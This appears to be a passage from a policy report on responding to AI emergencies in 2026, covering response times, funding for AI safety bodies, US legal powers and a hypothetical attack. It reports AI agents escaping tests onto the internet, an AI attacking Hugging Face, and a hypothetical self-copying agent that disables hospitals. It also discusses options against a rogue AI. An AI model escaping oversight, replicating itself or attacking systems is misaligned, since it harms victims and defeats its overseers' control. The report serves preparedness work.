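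### The cryptographic findings of December

The most recent episode involved information that could be dangerous if it spread. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic helped find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, passwords and private messages. The companies told the government about the findings, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and let only a small team, coordinating with the agency, continue it (summarised by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies' response on 5 December, announced no pause. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding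 safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The public record does not give dates for the discoveries, the companies' warning or the NSA's request, so the response time cannot be calculated from it. The NSA reportedly made a request, not an order, and there is no public evidence that either company would face a penalty for refusing. The companies may have agreed to more in private than they announced.

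Two rival companies issued a common position without a standards body to organise it, but their restrictions cover only their own staff and models. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She argues that no one can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. If Goldwasser is right, a pause at two companies would mainly give time to replace the weak systems.

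### Response times and the power to compel

The table uses the first alarm that clearly warranted action. If a company responded more than once, the table lists the first response that lasted.

| Episode | First alarm | Containing action | Response time | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 11 June | Models offline, 12 June | About a day | Commerce Department, by order |
| GPT-5.6 | Not public | Limited launch, 26 June | Unknown | OpenAI, at the White House's request |
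| Breach, on OpenAI's side | 27 June | Tests stopped from 19 July | 22 days | OpenAI |
| Breach, on Hugging Face's side | Week of 13 July | Attackers removed by 16 July | A few days at most | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's test intrusions | 23 July | Tests stopped, 23 July | Same day | Anthropic |
| Meta's and Google's test intrusions | Missing | Missing | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cryptographic findings | Not public | Access restricted by 5 December | Unknown | OpenAI and Anthropic |

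The same-day figure for Anthropic makes its response look faster than it was, because it counts only from when the company began looking. Most of the delay in the test incidents came before anyone with the authority to stop the model understood what it was doing. Only the Fable 5 case involved an official order, and the government acted quickly partly because Amazon's chief executive happened to be on the phone with the White House.

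Giving officials stronger powers to issue orders would have done little about the Hugging Face breach before 19 July. Hugging Face knew that an AI system was attacking it but did not know whose system it was, and OpenAI had the relevant records but had not connected them to the breach. Officials could have helped only if they had the right to see OpenAI's internal alerts. The June alert would have been the obvious time to use that right, because OpenAI's staff had looked at the evidence and let the test continue.

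Industry bodies played no reported part in any of these responses. SAFA did not exist yet, so its absence isn't evidence against it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned it in their July disclosures. The useful exchanges took place directly between companies or through public statements.

Anthropic's search is good evidence that sharing information about incidents helps developers find intrusions. Anthropic found three within three days of OpenAI's disclosure, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed since April. If OpenAI had warned other developers when its staff first saw agents on the internet in late May, Anthropic could have started looking about eight weeks earlier. SAFA's planned incident-reporting rules could require such warnings.

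The effect of a reporting duty would depend on its wording. A duty to report "serious" escapes might have failed in June, because the people on call did not think the escape was serious enough to stop the test. A duty to report any unauthorised internet access would have left them less room for judgement. Anthropic's incidents would have gone unreported even under that rule, because neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew that Claude was online. To find such cases, developers would also have to search their test records regularly.

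## Staff, money and legal powers available in an AI emergency

Companies and officials improvised most of their responses to the AI incidents of 2026. To do better, a body would need staff and money in place beforehand, and a legal way to deal with a company that refuses to help. The US government has strong legal powers, but its model-testing office is tiny.

### Budgets and staff

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). This is a ceiling, because Congress allotted "up to" $10 million in the text quoted by Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The money comes out of $55 million for AI work across NIST, CAISI's parent, as Members of the US House (2026) noted in a funding letter.

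The administration has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, June 2026). The money would help fund tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats and studies of Chinese models. Also in June, a House committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

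CAISI also lacks stable leadership. The administration hired one director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned in July, and the head of NIST has since run the office as well. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and in October it planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics worry that the move will politicise the center's findings, while others hope it will bring more influence and money. In an emergency, closer access to the president could speed up a decision, but losing three senior people would hurt CAISSI, which tells job applicants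 that its teams are small.

The UK AI Security Institute is much better funded. The ratio in the ABC News report implies a budget of about $80 million a year, and by 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* announced another £120 million for it, or $161 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the government spread the money over three years, the annual budget would rise by about two thirds. But the government is disbanding the institute's parent department, Computer Weekly reports. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, long enough for about three generations of frontier models.

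Published staff numbers for the EU AI Office vary because they count different people. The whole office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In July, Stan (2026) reported 36 staff in the unit that evaluates frontier models, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* also counts the unit for regulation and compliance, for a total of 71, and reports that about 40 more posts are expected in 2027. These may be largely the same as the 38 extra posts reported by McNeil (2026) in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office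 Actually Have?*).

The figures for FINRA and NERC in this table are rounded:

| Body | Money per year | Staff | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10–11 million | Small teams | US taxpayers |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million before the October increase | More than 100 technical staff | UK taxpayers |
| EU AI Office | No comparable figure | More than 140, about 40 of them on AI safety | EU budget |
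| Frontier Model Forum | No comparable figure | Small secretariat | Member companies |
| FINRA | More than $1 billion | About 4,000 | Brokerage firms |
| NERC | About $120 million | About 250 | Electricity users, through their utilities |

CAISI and the British institute are the fairest to compare, since both test frontier models and neither regulates developers. The EU AI Office also promotes AI use and research, so its safety unit is a better match for these two bodies than its full staff. FINRA's budget shows that an industry can finance a large regulator, but it mostly pays for supervising more than 3,000 firms, so it doesn't indicate how much an AI body would need. NERC is closer in size to what an AI body might become, although six regional organizations with their own budgets do much of its inspection work. The best-known figure for the Frontier Model Forum is a fund of more than $10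 million, but that money came partly from philanthropists and is for research grants.

### The cost of 100 engineers

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year, so a technical staff of 100 would cost $100 million a year. That is about ten times CAISI's budget, and it doesn't include offices, lawyers or computing power. If a dozen frontier developers split the $100 million equally, each would pay a little over $8 million a year, which the largest could easily afford.

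Ordinary federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, so 100 civil servants' salaries would total less than $20 million. CAISI could pay them out of the $28 million it has requested, if it could recruit them. Recruitment may be possible, since the British institute employs more than 100 technical staff on a total budget of about $80 million. It must pay most of them far less than Thomas's benchmark, so some experts evidently accept lower pay for public work.

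A staff of 100 engineers could keep only about 20 on duty around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post always filled takes more than four people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. All 100 would have to work shifts, leaving nobody to design tests during normal hours.

### What money alone does not buy

A well-funded testing body may still lack access to the model it needs to test. Nguyen and colleagues point out that US developers can refuse access, and that those that grant it require a non-disclosure agreement. The British institute also depends on cooperation. Narayan (2026), a UK minister, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that the institute works with leading developers to measure what their models can do. The EU AI Office has fewer technical staff but can compel access, one of the powers that Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement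 Phase Begins* (2026) calls "significant".

In an emergency, investigators would need the developer's logs more than the model. In June, OpenAI's records of its agents' actions would have been far more useful than another test of Sol. A voluntary body could get such logs through its membership agreement, and an agency could get them through a statute, but staff at either would need to be able to search them quickly. A developer that handed over millions of unsorted records might comply with the law without helping investigators much.

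Computing power is scarce for a similar reason. Reconstructing an attack may require running many copies of a model, and developers and cloud companies control most of the suitable chips. SAFA's founders could reserve some of these chips for emergencies on the day SAFA opened. A government agency would have to rent chips, borrow a public supercomputer or use the Defense Production Act to have its order filled first.

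Private employees can hold security clearances, but only the government can grant them. Thomas notes that foreign nationals cannot get the clearances needed for sensitive tests of hacking or biological abilities, and CAISI employs only US citizens. These restrictions rule out many AI researchers. A private body would also need secure rooms and networks.

Intelligence agencies decide who may see the secret information they collect, such as an intercepted message showing that a foreign military is behind an attack that looks like an AI system out of control. The NSA could warn cleared staff at a private body without revealing the source, but the body could not demand a warning. The British institute is better connected, since Narayan describes it as working with the national security community.

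NERC's information-sharing centre and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, both keep watch around the clock. Neither specialises in frontier models, but an AI body could send alerts through them more cheaply than it could build its own network. Someone who understands the models would still have to be on call.

### Compulsory powers of the US government

The US government has five main kinds of power it might use on a developer or the company hosting its model. Congress designed none of them for AI emergencies.

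| Power | What it could do | Main limit | Could a private body hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Stop foreign access to a model, sometimes with immediate effect | Does not directly stop use by Americans in the United States | No |
| Emergency economic powers | Freeze assets and ban transactions | The threat and the property or transaction need a foreign link | No |
| Defense Production Act | Give government orders priority and demand information | Mainly for obtaining goods and services, not stopping them | No |
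| Criminal investigation | Search premises and seize servers or data | Requires evidence of a crime, and US warrants stop at the border | No |
| Court orders | Order someone to stop, or a host to cut off a service | Requires a legal claim and a court with jurisdiction | Yes, by asking a judge |

Export controls are the only one of these powers known to have taken a frontier model offline. The Commerce Department can impose them on a single company by a letter that takes effect on receipt. But the letter about Fable 5 cut off American users as well only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. A developer that had verified its customers' nationality could block the foreign ones and keep serving the rest. Export controls also generally don't cover published technology, so they are little use against an open-weight model.

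The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president act after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The Treasury can then freeze a company's property and ban Americans from doing business with it, on the same day if necessary. These powers would work well against a foreign group that rents American servers, but poorly against an American developer whose model had escaped. Courts may also read the act narrowly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that it does not authorise tariffs.

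Under the Defense Production Act, the government could require companies to fill its orders for computing power or engineering help before those of commercial customers. It can also demand information from companies, as the Biden administration did when it made developers report their safety tests. Officials might argue that the act's power to allocate services lets them deny computing power to a dangerous model, but that would stretch a law meant to increase supply. Most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it. A private body could join a voluntary agreement under the act and receive protection from antitrust claims, but it could not issue orders under the act.

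Criminal investigators have the most direct means of stopping a machine. With a warrant, the FBI can enter a data centre and seize the servers, and a judge can sometimes approve remote action on many computers at once. In April 2021 the FBI deleted hackers' back doors from hundreds of private email servers in the United States with a court's approval, in some cases before the owners knew. Investigators must show probable cause that there is evidence of a crime, which may be difficult if a model escaped by accident and nobody intended harm.

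Private parties can also seek the last power, a court order. Since 2010, Microsoft has used civil lawsuits to take over internet addresses that criminals used to control infected computers. SAFA could bring a similar case if the runaway system had damaged SAFA's property or caused a breach of a contract with SAFA. Otherwise, a member or victim would have to sue. If a federal judge issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it.

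Congress could give a supervised body a limited version of the investigators' powers, such as demanding records from its members. Given the horseracing cases, the safest approach would be to require the supervisor's permission each time. The body still couldn't arrest anyone, freeze a bank account or seize a server. But it could prepare evidence for the officials who have those powers, which may save more time than having a weak power of its own.

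### Plans and exercises since 2025

CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025, after two exercises with AI companies and government agencies in 2024. The playbook lists what companies should report about a cyberattack involving AI and explains how CISA will pass on warnings. Reporting is voluntary. The playbook mostly covers attacks by people and would be awkward to apply to a developer whose own model was the attacker.

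In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that the government update its cyber incident playbooks to include AI systems and create a centre for sharing information about AI threats. This would speed up detection and repair, but the plan gave the government no new power to stop a model. Trump's order of June 2026 gave lead roles to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. This uses their existing staff but leaves more offices to consult before anyone acts.

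*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a RAND report, found more basic gaps. It divides the response into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. Developers and governments had no shared definition of a loss-of-control incident and no agreed warning signs that would trigger a response. The report also calls for clearer communication between the two and for containment plans made in advance. The lack of agreed warning signs resembles the problem OpenAI's staff faced in June 2026.

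RAND also ran an exercise in which people played senior US officials facing a wave of damaging cyberattacks. The players had trouble working out whether a foreign government, a terrorist group or an AI system acting by itself was responsible. This mattered because a threat of retaliation might stop a government but wouldn't stop an AI system. One exercise can't predict how real officials would behave, but it shows why they would need technical evidence within hours.

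The options are worse if a system has already spread widely. Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), also from RAND, considers shutting down large parts of the internet, destroying electronics with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and releasing a second AI to hunt the first. Vermeer found that all three would be difficult or very harmful, and might fail. It is therefore better to act while the system is still on identifiable servers.

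Britain's 2026 plans focus on public resources. The October package includes £65 million for monitoring disease and developing medical countermeasures, and £70 million for a centre that uses AI to find weak points in critical infrastructure. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in model credits to a new government laboratory for AI and biosecurity. The companies can contribute a lot of computing, but they do not run hospitals or order vaccines.

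None of these documents names a US official who could order a developer to switch off a model outside office hours. Frontier developers also have no regular public exercise like GridEx, which NERC organises every two years and last ran in November 2025. Utilities and officials use GridEx to practise responding to combined cyber and physical attacks. An industry body could start a similar exercise without any new law, and participants would soon find out which contact details were out of date.

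### A hypothetical attack from two countries

Suppose a small American company that belongs to no industry body has modified an open-weight model to work as an autonomous agent. The company runs copies on rented servers in Virginia and Frankfurt. The agent begins stealing passwords, copying itself to other servers and disabling hospital computers in both countries. The company's owner insists the problem is under control and refuses to stop the agent.

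A non-member could plausibly have a model this capable. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models performed as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

The hospitals would probably notice the failures first, without knowing that an AI system was behind them. A voluntary body could ask its members to search for the same stolen passwords and pass a warning to German companies within minutes, but it couldn't see the owner's logs. A supervised body could require its members to search, and perhaps cloud providers too if Congress extended its authority to them. In the United States, an agency could obtain the logs with a warrant and check them against secret intelligence, while German hospitals would report to their own authorities. The voluntary body might well be the fastest if its members were already looking.

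Once the pattern was clear, somebody would have to decide whether to shut down another company's servers. The voluntary body's experts could give an opinion quickly, but a group of large developers accusing a small rival would look self-interested, and the servers' owner might sue if the accusation was wrong. A supervised body would have the same expertise and could send its finding to an official on call. An agency could take responsibility for the decision, although the FBI, CISA and CAISI might first need to agree on who was in charge. CAISI could give technical advice, but with its present staff it would have trouble investigating a large attack while continuing its normal tests.

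The voluntary body cannot compel the owner to act, so its best move would be to call the cloud provider. Hosting contracts usually let a provider suspend a customer whose servers are attacking others. A cooperative provider could cut off the known copies in Virginia and Frankfurt within minutes, faster than any agency could get a warrant. A provider that was a member could have agreed to this in advance. If the provider refused, a victim might be able to get a court order.

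Legal backing would help a supervised body less here than one might expect. The company did not train a frontier model, so it might fall below Thomas's computing threshold for membership. Thomas's design also makes the supervisor, rather than the industry body, responsible for businesses that deploy open-weight models. The body could pass on the evidence and press the provider to act, but the supervisor would have to issue the order.

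The FBI could seize the servers in Virginia with a judge's warrant, but only German police or prosecutors, acting under German law, could seize those in Frankfurt. Both countries belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, whose members maintain 24-hour contact points and can quickly ask one another to preserve data. The EU AI Office may have no authority over a company that only rents servers in Europe.

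The two shutdowns would need to happen at the same time, because copies left running in Frankfurt could spread back to the United States. Police can coordinate on this scale, as they did in January 2021, when authorities in eight countries took control of the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to break into others. But that operation followed about two years of investigation, and the hospitals would need the agent stopped within two days. If the second country refused to help, American officials could block traffic from servers there and sanction their owner, but they could not be sure that the agent had stopped.

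Members of a voluntary body could lend engineers, donate computing power and give the hospitals models that can analyse real attack code. Hugging Face struggled to find such models in July. A supervised body could do the same and might have an emergency fund, if the statute let it save part of its levy. Only governments could send police, move patients between public hospitals, or require suppliers to fill hospitals' orders for replacement equipment first. The British plans come closest to preparing for this.

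To recover, the hospitals would have to clean their computers, change every stolen password and restore records from backups. A voluntary body could publish a description of the agent to help other companies search for hidden copies, but it couldn't stop the owner from renting servers elsewhere. A supervised body could propose a rule requiring providers to check who runs such agents, and its supervisor could make the rule binding. Prosecutors could charge the owner and ask a judge for conditions on any further use of the model. The hospitals could sue, but a small company would probably run out of money long before it had paid them all.
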